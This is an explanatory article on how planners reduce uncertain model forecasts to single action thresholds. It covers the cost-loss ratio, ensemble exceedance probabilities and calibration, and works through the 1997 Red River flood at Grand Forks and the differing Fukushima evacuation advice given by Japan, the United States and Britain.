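# How uncertain model results become single action thresholds in emergency planning and AI evaluation

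## How a range is reduced to one action level

Emergency planners depend on models of rivers, storms, radioactive fallout and volcanic ash. Because nobody knows next week's rainfall or tomorrow's wind exactly, these models give a range of possible outcomes. The official who acts on them usually has two options, such as ordering an evacuation or leaving people at home, or closing the airspace or keeping it open. Many decisions by users of weather forecasts are of this yes-or-no kind, often with some threshold for action, according to the National Research Council's *Uncertainty in Decision Making* (2006), a chapter from a study of American forecasting. Someone therefore has to reduce the range to one number that triggers an action, as in "evacuate if the river will pass 5 metres". The arithmetic is old and fairly simple, and most of the problems come from choices that people make in setting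 the number and then leave out of the plan.

In a hypothetical example, a town sits behind a levee whose top is at 5.0 m on the local river gauge. Heavy rain is coming, and forecasters want to know how high the river will peak in three days. They run their river model fifty times, each time with slightly different rainfall and soil moisture, and get peaks between 3.7 m and 5.5 m. The fifty runs are an *ensemble*, and the spread of their results is the *range*. The levee top is the *action level*, the fixed height at which the town must act. Eight of the fifty peaks are above it, so the forecasters estimate that the *exceedance probability*, the chance that the true peak will be above the action level, is 16%.

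Weather centres do the same with real ensembles. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) describes how users of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) can read the share of runs that contain an event as its probability. The rainfall system in *MW-Nowcast* (2026) likewise calculates the share of runs at or above a chosen rain rate. The town still needs to know how high the probability must be before it evacuates. A *trigger* combines an action level with that required probability. Evacuating when the river stays inside the levee is a *false alarm*, and staying when the river comes over it is a *miss*.

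### Three choices behind one number

The town has to choose which quantity to compare with a threshold. The height at the gauge is convenient, but the official might care more about the depth of water in the lowest street, or might have to work from rainfall because the river rises too fast. The European Flood Awareness System (EFAS), which notifies national authorities of coming floods, uses return periods. A river exceeds its 5-year level once every five years on average. For catchments smaller than 1,000 km², EFAS bases its flash-flood notices on a runoff index that combines forecast rain with soil moisture, according to slides from the Technical University of Catalonia (UPC).

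Two quantities can also sound so alike that people don't notice they are choosing between them. American flood insurance law refers to the 100-year flood, the flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any year. The National Research Council's *Levee Certification* (2000) describes confusion over whether a levee had to hold back that flood or reduce the yearly chance of flooding to 1 in 100. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) decided that levees had to hold back the flood, and required their tops to be 3 feet above the 100-year level to allow for waves, wind and other uncertainties. On average this cut the yearly chance of flooding to about 1 in 230, a much stricter standard than Congress apparently wanted.

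Officials also have to choose which point in the range to use. In the river example, the median peak, with half the runs above and half below, is 4.6 m, the 90th percentile is about 5.1 m, and the highest run is 5.5 m. The river stays inside its levee at the median but floods at either of the higher figures. The National Research Council reports that clients of one large private forecasting company often want both the "worst case" and the forecaster's best guess. British emergency planners use a "reasonable worst case", a severe scenario chosen after they have discarded those they judge too improbable.

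The last choice is the required probability. Under the guide for the version due in February 2026, EFAS sends a formal notification when the chance of exceeding the 5-year level is at least 50%, and an informal one from 40%. A "pre-tasking" request, a further step closer to the event, requires the median forecast to exceed the 20-year level. The flash-flood notices in the UPC slides require only 30%. An older EFAS rule for formal notifications also used 30%, but it required that probability in three consecutive forecasts, along with a separate single-run forecast above the level. EFAS also introduced a new way of computing the probability when it revised its criteria for version 5.2. Given these differences, the rise from 30% to 50% does not by itself show that the system has become less likely to warn.

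The geographer Gilbert White, who took part in the early American discussions, recalled that the insurance administrators chose the 100-year flood because "they initially had to have some figure to use". He would have preferred different criteria for different places.

### The cost-loss rule

For the required probability there is at least a standard calculation. It goes back to the early twentieth century, and Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, gives a clear account of it. Let C be the cost of acting and L the loss if the event comes and nobody has acted. In the simplest version, action protects completely. There are four possible outcomes:

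| | Flood comes | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Town evacuates | C | C |
| Town stays | L | 0 |

Evacuation costs C whether or not the river floods. Staying costs L if it floods and nothing otherwise, so if the probability of a flood is p, staying costs pL on average. Evacuation is cheaper on average when C is less than pL, so the rule is to evacuate when p is greater than C/L, the *cost-loss ratio*. If evacuation costs €1 million and a flood without evacuation costs €10 million, the ratio is 0.1 and the town should evacuate when the chance of a flood exceeds 10%.

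An official who follows this rule will raise many false alarms. At a probability just above 10%, about nine evacuations in ten turn out to be unnecessary, and the rule still recommends every one of them, since a single miss costs as much as ten evacuations. Over a long series of forecasts the average expense, in the form that CAWCR, the Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research, gives it, is C for every hit, C for every false alarm and L for every miss, divided by the number of forecasts. Raising the required probability removes false alarms and adds misses. The ratio sets the rate of exchange between the two. (Whether people given a probability really decide like this is a separate matter, which psychologists have studied in experiments.)

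Complete protection is unrealistic for a town because an evacuation moves people but not buildings. Richardson accounts for this by allowing a different value in each of the table's four cells. The probability required to justify acting is then the cost of acting divided by the part of the loss that acting can avert. Suppose that €5 million of the €10 million loss is damage to buildings, which happens with or without an evacuation. Only the other €5 million counts, so the ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the 16% forecast no longer justifies an evacuation. An error in L can therefore reverse the decision even when the forecast stays the same.

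### The same rule as a percentile

Under the cost-loss rule, choosing a point in the range and choosing a required probability are the same decision. Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2015), in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, show that acting when the exceedance probability is at least C/L is equivalent to acting when the (1 − C/L) quantile of the forecast is at or above the action level. When C/L is 0.1, that quantile is the 90th percentile.

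The height that only 10% of the runs exceed is above 5.0 m exactly when more than 10% of the runs are above 5.0 m. So an official who always compares the median with the levee top has adopted a cost-loss ratio of 0.5, probably without knowing it, and treats an evacuation as half as bad as an unprepared flood. An official who compares the highest of fifty runs with the levee top acts when even one run, or 2% of them, is above it.

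Now let the forecast errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and compare two forecasts for the same town.

| | Wide forecast | Narrow forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median peak | 4.6 m | 4.6 m |
| Standard deviation | 0.40 m | 0.25 m |
| Levee top above median, in standard deviations | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Exceedance probability | 15.9% | 5.5% |
| 90th percentile | 5.11 m | 4.92 m |
| Average loss if the town stays | €1.59 million | €0.55 million |
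| Cheaper choice if evacuation costs €1 million | evacuate | stay |

The two forecasts have the same median to the centimetre, and the levee top is 0.4 m above it. On the wide forecast, 0.4 m is one standard deviation, so under a normal distribution the water has about a 16% chance of rising above the levee. On the narrow forecast it is 1.6 standard deviations, and the chance drops to a little over 5%. With a ratio of 0.1, the town should evacuate on the wide forecast and stay on the narrow one, and the decision changes at a standard deviation of about 0.31 m. An official who receives only the figure 4.6 m cannot tell whether the town should evacuate.

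The plan could account for the spread with a safety margin. For a ratio of 0.1, the margin is 1.28 standard deviations, so the town would evacuate at a median forecast of about 4.49 m if the standard deviation is always 0.40 m, and at 4.68 m if it is always 0.25 m. A fixed instruction to evacuate at 4.5 m is therefore right for one combination of spread and costs but wrong for most others.

FEMA's 3-foot requirement was a margin of this kind, applied nationwide. The National Research Council reports that when the Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) calculated its effect on individual rivers, a levee that met it had a 45.3% chance of containing the 100-year flood in East Peoria, Illinois, and a 99.9% chance in West Sacramento, California. In 1996 the two agencies tried certifying levees by an average instead, requiring the expected yearly chance of flooding to be below 1%. FEMA then found that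 levees designed to this standard would have only a 50 to 75% chance of containing the 100-year flood, and the agencies withdrew the standard. From March 1997 they kept the 3 feet where it gave a 90 to 95% chance of containing that flood. Where it gave less, they required a levee high enough to give 90%, and where it gave more, they allowed a lower levee that gave 95%. Under this rule East Peoria needed a margin of 5.6 feet, and Hamburg, Iowa, only 1.6. USACE's *Certification of Levee Systems for the National Flood Insurance Program* describes guidance the agency later drafted, which kept the 90–95% band and added back a minimum margin of 2 feet.

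### Values close to the threshold

Often an official has only a measurement and a pass mark, with no forecast distribution. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, study a case from manufacturing. Buyers grade a factory with an index of how comfortably its parts stay within tolerance, and commonly approve it if the index, estimated from perhaps 20 to 50 parts, is at least 1.33. Jiang and Yang prove that if the true index is exactly 1.33, the chance of approval approaches one half as the sample grows. The proof assumes that one side of the tolerance is tighter than the other, which is usually true. The estimates scatter about evenly around the true value, so about half fall below 1.33, and a larger sample narrows the scatter without moving its centre.

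Close to the line, but not on it, sample size does help. Suppose that the river gauge gives readings with a random error of 0.20 m (one standard deviation), and that the town acts if the average of several readings is above 5.0 m. The chance that it acts is then:

| True level | 1 reading | 4 readings | 16 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 m | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4.98 m | 46% | 42% | 34% |
| 4.90 m | 31% | 16% | 2% |

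At 4.90 m every such decision to act is a false alarm, and sixteen readings nearly eliminate these false alarms, but at 4.98 m they reduce them only slightly. Jiang and Yang show that the band of true values in which the two outcomes are almost equally likely narrows with the square root of the sample size, so the town needs four times as many readings to halve its width.

Comparing a confidence bound with the threshold is another way to choose which error to prefer. *Nonlinear Amplification of Finite-Sample Uncertainty in Capability-Based Decisions* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) describes a rule under which the buyer approves a factory only if a lower confidence bound, a deliberately pessimistic estimate, clears the threshold. With a 95% bound, a factory exactly at the line passes 5% of the time instead of half. Factories a little better than the line now have the 50% chance of passing, so the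 buyer will reject some of them. For the river, where a miss does more harm than a false alarm, the upper bound is the sensible one. With sixteen readings, the town would act half the time at a true level of about 4.92 m and 95% of the time at 5.0 m.

### More runs do not correct a wrong model

The readings in the table have only *sampling error*, which averages out. If the gauge is mounted 10 cm too low on its post, sixteen readings will agree closely on the wrong level, and averaging them won't correct it. Averaging more results from the same model likewise doesn't remove *model uncertainty*, the doubt about whether the model itself is right.

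Ensembles contain both sampling error and errors shared by every run. If the fifty runs are independent draws, their estimate of 16% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With ten runs it would be about 12, which is too large for a decision at a 10% threshold. More runs are therefore useful, up to a point. In an idealised study of a perfectly reliable ensemble, Richardson found that going from ten runs to fifty benefited every user, and that for rare events, users with low cost-loss ratios could gain from several hundred. But all fifty runs of the river model use the same riverbed survey. If the bed has silted up since then, every predicted peak is too low, and adding runs would not correct the error.

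A model's forecast can also have too little spread. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues include an artificial test case in which the spread is a third of what it should be. The same error in the wide river forecast would reduce an exceedance probability of 16% to about 0.1%, too low to prompt an evacuation. Smaller errors also matter, especially for rarer events. Under Jiang and Yang's formula for such tails, a 10% error in the standard deviation changes the exceedance probability by roughly 15% of its value for the wide forecast and by about a third for the narrow one.

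The cost-loss rule requires *calibrated* forecasts, meaning that when forecasters give an event a 10% chance, it must follow about 10% of the time. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states this condition and does not use C/L directly as an operating threshold. Forecasters can often correct poor calibration by relabelling their forecasts, so that a stated 10% becomes 20% if the event has followed 20% of the time. But this needs many past cases. A weather service has thousands of rainy days to learn from, while a town may have two or three floods near the top of its levee, under conditions that have since changed.

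Practitioners supplement the probability with judgement. Before issuing a pre-tasking request, EFAS also considers four things the probability does not include: whether the spread is narrow, whether the model has performed adequately on that river, whether it started from the right amount of water in the catchment, and whether reservoirs disturb the flow.

The spread between several models is not automatically a probability distribution. If one model out of four shows the river above the levee, the chance of a flood is 25% only if the four deserve equal trust and together cover what might happen. Models that share data and assumptions can all be wrong in the same direction. EFAS calculates flood probabilities by combining forecasts driven by four weather models, so somebody has to decide how much each one counts. In an older presentation, EFAS gave the single forecast of the German weather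 service a weight of 17%, the single ECMWF forecast 23%, and each ensemble run 1.2%, which implies fifty runs. If only the German forecast showed a flood, the combined probability would be 17% with these weights and about 2% if all 52 forecasts were weighted equally. At a ratio of 0.1, the town would act on the first probability but not on the second. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) makes the more general point that a poor way of combining probabilities causes extra loss only where the combined figure and the true probability fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

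For a single decision, these doubts do not seem to need a second layer of probability. Expected utility is always linear in the probabilities, even when utility is non-linear in money, so only the average of the possible probabilities matters. The National Research Council compares two seasonal forecasts with identical published probabilities, one of which is based on less certain figures, and argues that a user with non-linear utility should value them differently. That seems mistaken for a single decision, but the extra doubt does matter if the official can wait for a better forecast, or if decisions in many towns depend on the same wrong probability.

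### Whose ratio, and what price

Even with a perfect forecast, no single trigger is right for everyone exposed to flooding from the same river. Richardson lists cost-loss ratios from studies of real users: 0.03 for raisin growers, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists, 0.01 to 0.12 for airlines deciding how much fuel to load, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. The National Research Council reports that some American road agencies treat roads at any chance of precipitation, which implies a ratio near zero for much the same job as gritting. A forecaster who converts the range into a yes or no picks one ratio for all these users. In Richardson's example of rain forecasts five days ahead, the single yes-or-no forecast had no value for users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6, and all the ratios in his list are below 0.2. The useful band depends on how common the event is, so these figures do not carry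 over to floods. An evacuation order unavoidably has the same defect, because a warehouse, a school and a nursing home have different costs of moving but receive the same order.

Published estimates of a forecast's value can also be higher than officials usually achieve, because an official has to fix the trigger before the season begins. For each ratio, *MW-Nowcast* reports the best result among the attainable probability thresholds. The road-icing researchers do much the same and note that this gives the maximum potential value.

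Deaths are harder to put a number on. Palmer and Richardson give the example of a governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city, and they include human suffering in the loss, which they assume can in principle be given a numerical value. The decision is sensitive to that value. If the town decides that its original €10 million undervalued the lives at risk and doubles the figure, the ratio falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the narrow forecast of 5.5% now justifies the evacuation it ruled out before. Richardson avoids putting a price on lives by giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, then finding the probability of disaster at which the official is indifferent between paying for protection and taking the risk. That probability is probably easier for an official to state than the worth of a life. But in the simple two-cost case it is also the trigger, so the method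 records the official's preference rather than deriving it.

The rule also minimises an average over many occasions, but a town may face this decision only once in a generation. The National Research Council gives the example of a shopkeeper who orders the number of winter coats that is best on average, then goes bankrupt in an early warm year before good years can make up for it. Someone who cannot survive the loss should act at a lower probability than C/L. Richardson thinks most users are probably risk-averse, but how far below C/L they should act varies from user to user.

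## The Red River flood at Grand Forks, 1997

Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota, face each other across the Red River, and in 1997 they had to make much the same decision as the levee town. After a winter of record snow, the National Weather Service (NWS) warned that the spring melt could bring a record flood, and gave two heights for its crest, 47.5 and 49 feet. The cities prepared for 52 feet. Their dikes failed on 18 April, and four days later the river crested at 54.35 feet. The *Executive Summary* of the NWS assessment puts the damage around the two cities at $3.6 billion and attributes no deaths directly to the flood. According to the City of Grand Forks' *1997 Flood*, 90% of Grand Forks and all of East Grand Forks had to leave.

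### Two assumptions about precipitation

Both figures came from the same river model, which forecasters ran 60 days ahead assuming a normal spring warm-up. The river would reach 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and 49 feet if a normal amount fell. Neither run allowed for a wetter spring than usual. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* explains that the service originally developed the dry scenario for questions about river transport.

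The higher figure was therefore a middle estimate. The river at East Grand Forks reached or passed the higher figure for six of twelve outlooks between 1980 and 1997. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery* reports, from interviews after the flood, that many users nevertheless took the two figures for a minimum and a maximum. The 1.5 feet between them was only the amount that normal spring precipitation would add to the crest. The figures did not account for errors in the snow survey, in the timing of the melt, or in the conversion of flow into height.

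The service's table of past outlooks shows that the gap between the two figures was a poor guide to the forecast's error. In the eleven outlooks before 1997, the crest came between the two figures (or exactly on the upper one) five times, above both four times and below both twice. The gap was 11 feet in 1980 and at least 2 feet in every outlook before 1997. The 1997 gap was smaller, so anyone who read it as a margin of error would have taken that year's outlook for the most precise in the series.

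The 1979 flood gave people more reason to trust the number. The service had forecast 49 feet that year and the river had crested at 48.8, the record until 1997, according to the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003). The cities had survived that flood, so an outlook only 0.2 feet higher reassured many residents. On 8 April the *Grand Forks Herald* wrote that experts were still forecasting "a maximum 49-foot crest". In interviews from May 1997, quoted in the online textbook *Oceanography in the 21st Century*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. found that some decision-makers regarded 49 feet as exact, while others allowed for errors of 1 to 6 feet.

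Repetition made the 49-foot figure look even more certain. The National Weather Service's timetable of the flood shows the same outlook on 27 February, 13 March and 27 March. On 3 April the model indicated that the peak might be well below 49 feet, but forecasters were reluctant to lower the figure. A blizzard on 5 and 6 April then brought one to three inches of precipitation. Since more than the normal amount had fallen, forecasters dropped the words "with normal precipitation", but they did not calculate a new estimate and kept repeating 49 feet until 13 April.

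### The error in the rating curve

The first full crest forecast, on 14 April, was 50 feet. Forecasters then raised it in small steps, to 53 feet on the morning of the 18th and 54 feet that evening. Each step encouraged crews to add "just one more foot" to the dikes, until it was too late to move their resources to critical buildings or higher neighbourhoods.

The forecast of how much water would come had not changed. Forecasters convert flow into height with a *rating curve*, which hydrologists draw from past measurements. At East Grand Forks the highest flow on record was 82,000 cubic feet per second, from 1979, and the forecast for 1997 was 110,000. The software extrapolated the curve to the higher flow without an explicit warning. But the riverbed downstream is so flat that water backs up, and the same flow can produce quite different heights depending on ice, debris and whether the river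 is rising or falling.

According to a hydraulic analysis in the assessment, the forecast height was about 3.8 feet too low. In that analysis, the flat channel accounts for 2.0 feet of the error, bridges for 0.8, and a peak in flow that the model missed for 0.4. The remaining 0.6 feet is unexplained. The error is an example of model uncertainty, because every run of an ensemble would have used the same faulty curve to convert flow to height.

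The Army Corps of Engineers had another rating curve, made for an unbuilt flood-control project in Grand Forks. The Corps later explained that it had not shared the curve because it was a draft design tool, and that the Corps had no reason to think the curve more accurate until flows exceeded the 1979 record. The National Research Council concludes that, in hindsight, the Corps's method gave the better estimate.

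### What a stated range would have shown

Nobody gave the cities a probability that the river would overtop their levees, but one can be estimated. *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), by the statistician Nate Silver, reports that past forecasts had errors of about 9 feet in either direction and that the levees could handle a crest of about 51 feet. If nine in ten errors fall within those 9 feet, and errors are normally distributed around the outlook of 49 feet, the standard deviation is about 5.5 feet and the 90% range for the crest is 40 to 58 feet. The river then has about a 36% chance of rising above 51 feet.

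The reliability of this figure depends on the 9 feet, the 51 feet and the distribution of the errors. In the service's table, both 9-foot errors at East Grand Forks, in 1985 and 1994, came from forecasts that were too high. Before 1997, the largest error in the dangerous direction, with the forecast too low, was 4.3 feet, in 1989. On average, the higher outlook figure had been 1.7 feet above the crest. The phrase "either way" is therefore wrong for this gauge. At Fargo, upstream on the same river, the crest exceeded the outlook by 6.3 feet in 1984 and 7.3 feet in 1989, so forecasts in the region had sometimes been much too low.

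The 51-foot figure is also doubtful. City officials had added a 3-foot buffer to the 49-foot outlook, for a total of 52 feet. The Corps reported that all the breaches and overtoppings seemed to have occurred between 51.6 and 53.0 feet. Trouble started at a slightly lower level. The University of North Dakota's *Flood of '97 Timeline* puts the river at 51.42 feet at 2:45 a.m. on 18 April and records boils (water forcing its way up behind a dike) in Lincoln Park by 4:15. A saturated dike can fail before the water reaches its top, so the true limit was probably a range spanning a foot or two.

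The table below repeats the reconstruction with the eleven errors from before 1997.

| Assumption about errors | Crest above 51 ft | Crest above 52 ft | Crest of 54.35 ft or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% within 9 feet, centred on 49 | 36% | 29% | 16% |
| Spread of the eleven errors, centred on 49 | 33% | 25% | 12% |
| The same errors, corrected for the average over-forecast | 20% | 14% | 5% |
| Simple count of past outlooks | 2 of 11 | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

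The first three rows depend on the errors being normally distributed, which eleven cases are too few to confirm, and two very large over-forecasts account for most of the spread. The last row doesn't depend on this, but it is very imprecise because one case in eleven is compatible with a true chance anywhere from well under 1% to about 41%. The service noted that its sample was small and that attaching probabilities to it took some judgement.

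Both the National Research Council and the textbook's summary of Pielke's work put the past error at about 10%, or 5 feet in 1997. That is close to the table's average error as a percentage of the crest. But individual errors can exceed the average. Someone who added 10% to the outlook and treated the result, 53.9 feet, as the maximum would have been half a foot short of the crest.

Even the lowest probability estimated for 52 feet, 1 in 11, would have justified much more preparation. Multiplied by the eventual damage of $3.6 billion, it gives an average loss of about $330 million. The Corps had used the February outlook to obtain $8 million for early flood-fighting. Nobody knew the size of the loss in advance, and higher dikes might have failed from seepage anyway, so raising the dikes was not necessarily the right response. But buying insurance, moving valuables or preparing a second line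 of defence was probably worthwhile under any estimate in the table.

The assumptions matter more when choosing a dike height. To limit the chance of overtopping to 10%, the cities would have needed dikes of about 56.0 feet under the assumptions in the first row, 54.7 feet under those in the second and 52.9 feet under those in the third. Dikes of 52.9 feet would have been too low for the actual flood.

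### Who should have set the level

The assessment suggests that the forecasters had probably never calculated how large their errors were, which is a milder criticism than the charge that they knew and withheld the figures. After the flood, it recommended that the regional forecast centre investigate calculating the errors in its past outlooks. The forecasters did attach verbal qualifications to the outlook, and their model could not produce probabilities, but they could have calculated their past errors with little more than subtraction.

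Local officials set a design height by adding 3 feet to an outlook that had even odds of being too low. They had wanted a single number, and the National Research Council describes the result as a "de facto" transfer of responsibility from the city to the weather service. The council also points to Fargo's alternative of giving up certain streets to save other parts of the city, while Grand Forks and East Grand Forks tried to save everything.

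Pielke's *Who decides?* (1999) examines these responsibilities. According to the textbook's summary of his analysis, local government is responsible for decisions about fighting a flood, and the NWS should not determine how much risk a community faces. The NWS should understand its own uncertainty and communicate it better. Pielke also wanted local decision-makers to rely less on forecasts.

This division of labour fits the cost-loss rule, in which the forecaster supplies the probability and the town supplies the costs. The NWS could not know what another foot of dike was worth to Grand Forks, or which neighbourhood the city would sacrifice. But the city needed to know the risk at each height to choose a level of risk, and the 49-foot figure came without a probability. By repeating that figure for weeks, the forecasters in practice helped to choose the risk. Pielke seems right about who should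 decide, but the principle does not excuse the NWS for 1997, or officials who could have asked how far off past outlooks had been. *Caveant admonitus* ("Let the forewarned beware"), a later review of the warning system, also faults forecasters for communicating uncertainty poorly and decision-makers for misunderstanding it.

Whether a stated range would have changed the outcome is less clear. In the service's interviews, some users wanted a single best estimate and some a full probability distribution. Others would accept a range but use only its highest value, or wanted one only if it was narrow, about two feet wide. A 90% range that reflected the actual uncertainty at Grand Forks was around 15 feet wide. Morss and Wahl (2007) applied a framework from medical and business ethics to the flood and identified a trade-off between the desire for certainty and the risk of missed events.

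At a press conference in March 1997, an NWS representative promised "more water than you've ever seen before". The warning included no number, but it prompted a sharp rise in sales of federal flood insurance. Households deciding whether to insure needed to know only that a serious flood was likely enough, whereas the engineers had to know how high to build.

### Probabilistic outlooks since 1997

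The National Weather Service corrected the rating curve before the flood was over. Its *Actions Taken Following the Red River of the North Flood of 1997* (1998) reports that by August 1998 the service was also changing its software to warn forecasters more explicitly when they were using an extended curve. By then it had also made the Red River its first priority for a probabilistic system, after a trial on the Des Moines River. In MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007), an official of the service said that forecasters had begun to stress uncertainty in stronger terms and were using the 1997 flood as a case study.

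The new system, the Advanced Hydrologic Prediction Service, starts the model from the current state of the snow, soil and rivers and runs it with the weather of each of about 40 past years. Forecasters can weight those years by the seasonal climate outlook. Unlike the two figures from 1997, the resulting ensemble of crests lets a city find the height for any exceedance probability it chooses.

The new outlooks had an early test at Fargo in 2009. In March the service gave the river a 50% chance of reaching 38.6 feet, as MPR News' *Forecasters project major Red River flooding* (2009) reported. The river reached a record 40.8 feet. The outlook had given that height about a 5% chance, according to MPR News' *Myriad factors led to off-base Fargo-Moorhead flood predictions* (2013). The flood still caught Fargo and neighbouring Moorhead by surprise, so the published probability had evidently not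 led them to prepare for it.

One flood can't show that the 5% probability was wrong, because 5% events sometimes happen. But the spread looks narrow. If both figures came from the same outlook and errors were normally distributed, the standard deviation was about 1.3 feet, while the old outlooks at Fargo had typical errors of about 4.3 feet. With that older spread, the chance of a crest of at least 40.8 feet would have been about 30%. The new model may well have been better, but its runs all shared any errors in how it treated soil and standing water.

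In 2013, by contrast, the forecast was too high. The outlook for Fargo was 38 to 42 feet, with a 50% chance of topping 40, and a forecaster urged people to prepare for a record (MPR News, *Why was the Fargo flood forecast off by so much?*, 2013). The river barely passed 33 feet and came nowhere near most of the sandbag dikes. The model had not adequately allowed for soil dried out by drought, or for the marshes and hollows that held back meltwater. The Associated Press (2013) described the outlook simply as "an early forecast of 40 feet", so the public could end up with one number even when forecasters published a range.

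When sandbags cost little compared with a flood, it would often be worth acting under the cost-loss rule even if the alarm is as likely as not to be false. There is less evidence that officials use the probabilities this way. The National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006) reports the National Weather Service's view that specialists used its probabilistic river products but emergency managers had not yet widely adopted them. Most customers in a survey wanted information about uncertainty, but they were much less interested in probabilities.

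The outlooks and the daily forecasts inform different stages of the decision. *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management* (Hoss, 2013) found that the daily forecasts available to local emergency managers still gave single water levels for the next four days. In past floods, these forecasts had been off by up to several feet and tended to be too low, especially at longer lead times. At least until 2013, a city could consult probabilities when it planned its dikes in March, but had to add its own margin to a single figure when it decided in April whether to order an evacuation.

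## Radiation emergencies: Fukushima and the British exercises

Anyone at Grand Forks could watch the river rise, but after a nuclear accident officials may have to order an evacuation before any radioactive material has escaped from the reactor. The radiation dose people would receive varies from village to village and depends on the size of the release, which even the plant's engineers may not know for days. Governments handled this uncertainty differently in March 2011, after a tsunami cut power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan.

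### From a release to a dose

A plume model starts from a *source term*, a description of how much of each radioactive substance escapes, when, for how long and at what height. The model calculates how the forecast winds carry this material, how turbulence spreads it and how much settles on the ground, particularly where rain falls. Other models then convert the concentrations in air and soil into doses. In Britain the Met Office ran the plume model and Public Health England (PHE) calculated the doses, according to *Presenting Uncertain Information in Radiological Emergencies*, a report by French, Argyris and colleagues for the UK Atmospheric Dispersion Modelling Liaison Committee.

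The dose from one substance at one place can be calculated in a few steps. Suppose that 10¹⁶ becquerels of iodine-131 escape, and that each becquerel released adds 10⁻⁷ becquerel-seconds per cubic metre to the exposure at a farm downwind. The exposure there is then 10⁹ becquerel-seconds per cubic metre. An adult outdoors who breathes 1.2 cubic metres an hour inhales about 330,000 becquerels. If each inhaled becquerel gives the thyroid 0.15 microsieverts, the thyroid dose is 50 millisieverts (mSv). A release four times as large in the same weather gives 200 mSv.

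Officials then compare the dose with an action level. The level for staying indoors is usually lower than the level for leaving, because leaving is more disruptive. Japan's guidelines in 2011 called for sheltering at a projected dose of 10 mSv and evacuation at 50 mSv. A plan can also use a direct measurement, such as the radiation at the plant's fence.

In the first hours, uncertainty about the source term usually matters most, followed by uncertainty about the weather, especially the arrival of fronts and rain. Carter and French suggested in 2003 that analysts treat the error in a forecast dose as lognormal, so that the true dose may be several times higher or lower. Analysts would then map the probability of exceeding the action level for several sizes of error. If the forecast dose at the farm is a fifth of the action level, the chance that the true dose exceeds the level is 8% for a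 standard deviation of half an order of magnitude (roughly a factor of three), 24% for a whole order and 32% for one and a half. Carter and French conceded that choosing the standard deviation was a matter of judgement, and they failed to convince the meteorologists on a European project that the maps would be feasible or useful.

An ensemble replaces this assumed error with many runs. Sørensen (2019) describes a system that combines 25 weather forecasts with 19 source terms, which makes 475 runs of the plume model. For each place, the exceedance probability is

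P = Σ fᵢ × Iᵢ

where fᵢ is the weight of run i, the weights add up to 1, and Iᵢ is 1 if the run exceeds the action level and 0 if it does not. Equal weights, which reduce this to the plain share of runs used for the river, are hard to defend for source terms. Suppose that the four largest source terms exceed the level in all 25 forecasts and the other fifteen never do. Equal weights then give a probability of 21%. If engineers think that there is only a 2% chance of a release as large as any of those four, the probability is 2%, from exactly the same runs.

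### Three sets of advice in March 2011

Japan ordered everyone within 20 km of the plant to leave on 12 March, and on 15 March it told people between 20 and 30 km to stay indoors. The government had a plume model but no usable estimate of the release to put into it, so it based the distances on the state of the reactors rather than on its guideline doses of 10 and 50 mSv.

The American advice did refer to a dose. In a press release on 16 March (NRC, 2011), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised US residents within 50 miles (80 km) of the plant to evacuate, the same advice it would have given in the United States. American officials recommend such measures if people could receive more than 10 mSv to the body or 50 mSv to the thyroid (1 and 5 rem in American units). This action level does not specify how probable the dose must be, and almost any dose "could" occur if the assumed release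 is large enough.

The commission had to assume a release without knowing much about the reactors. That April, its officials told an advisory panel that the advice depended on incomplete information and on assumptions about the reactors' condition, according to 6abc's *NRC* (2011). In June, the NRC (2011) told Senator Jim Webb in a letter that its communications with knowledgeable Japanese officials had been limited.

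British ministers had to decide whether UK nationals should leave Tokyo. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), led by the government's chief scientific adviser, John Beddington, first met on 13 March to advise COBR, the government's crisis committee. *JB's advice about Fukushima* (Thomas, 2013) reproduces the minutes, which show that SAGE had no direct information from the Japanese authorities. SAGE considered the most likely scenario to be one in which cooling continued and emissions stayed modest.

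For the reasonable worst case, the advisers assumed that cooling failed, a reactor's pressure vessel burst and the molten core reacted with the concrete below. They also assumed an explosion that carried radioactive material up to 500 metres, a wind towards Tokyo, and rain that brought the material down. Even then, they expected very little of it to reach Tokyo, about 250 km away according to the minutes. They agreed unanimously that British nationals did not need to leave, since people could shelter indoors while the plume passed. At the next meeting they considered an "enhanced" case, with releases from three reactor cores and from spent fuel equivalent to six more, and reached the same conclusion.

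| | Japan | United States | Britain, for Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | leave within 20 km, stay indoors to 30 km | leave within 80 km | no need to leave |
| Assumed release | no usable estimate | based on assumptions about the reactors' condition | one core, later three cores and spent fuel |
| Dose level | in the guidelines, but not used to draw the circles | 10 mSv to the body or 50 mSv to the thyroid | none in the minutes |
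| Point in the range | none; fixed distances | a dose that "could" occur | reasonable worst case, with wind and rain towards Tokyo |

We cannot tell from the distances alone which of these choices caused the disagreement. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that dose falls with distance to the power 1.5. Extending the circle from 20 km to 80 km then requires a release eight times as large, or an action level one-eighth as high. The American action level for the body was a fifth of Japan's level for evacuation, so using the American level, a release only 1.6 times as large would be enough to extend the circle to 80 km. Japan did not calculate its circle this way, but the example shows how two governments could choose very different distances without disagreeing much about the reactors.

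SAGE used its worst case to justify doing nothing, though worst cases are usually used to justify action. The argument is sound if the case really is close to the worst. If the dose in Tokyo would stay below the action level even then, nobody needs to know how likely that case is. But the minutes contain no dose figures, so a reader cannot tell how far below the action level the worst-case dose was.

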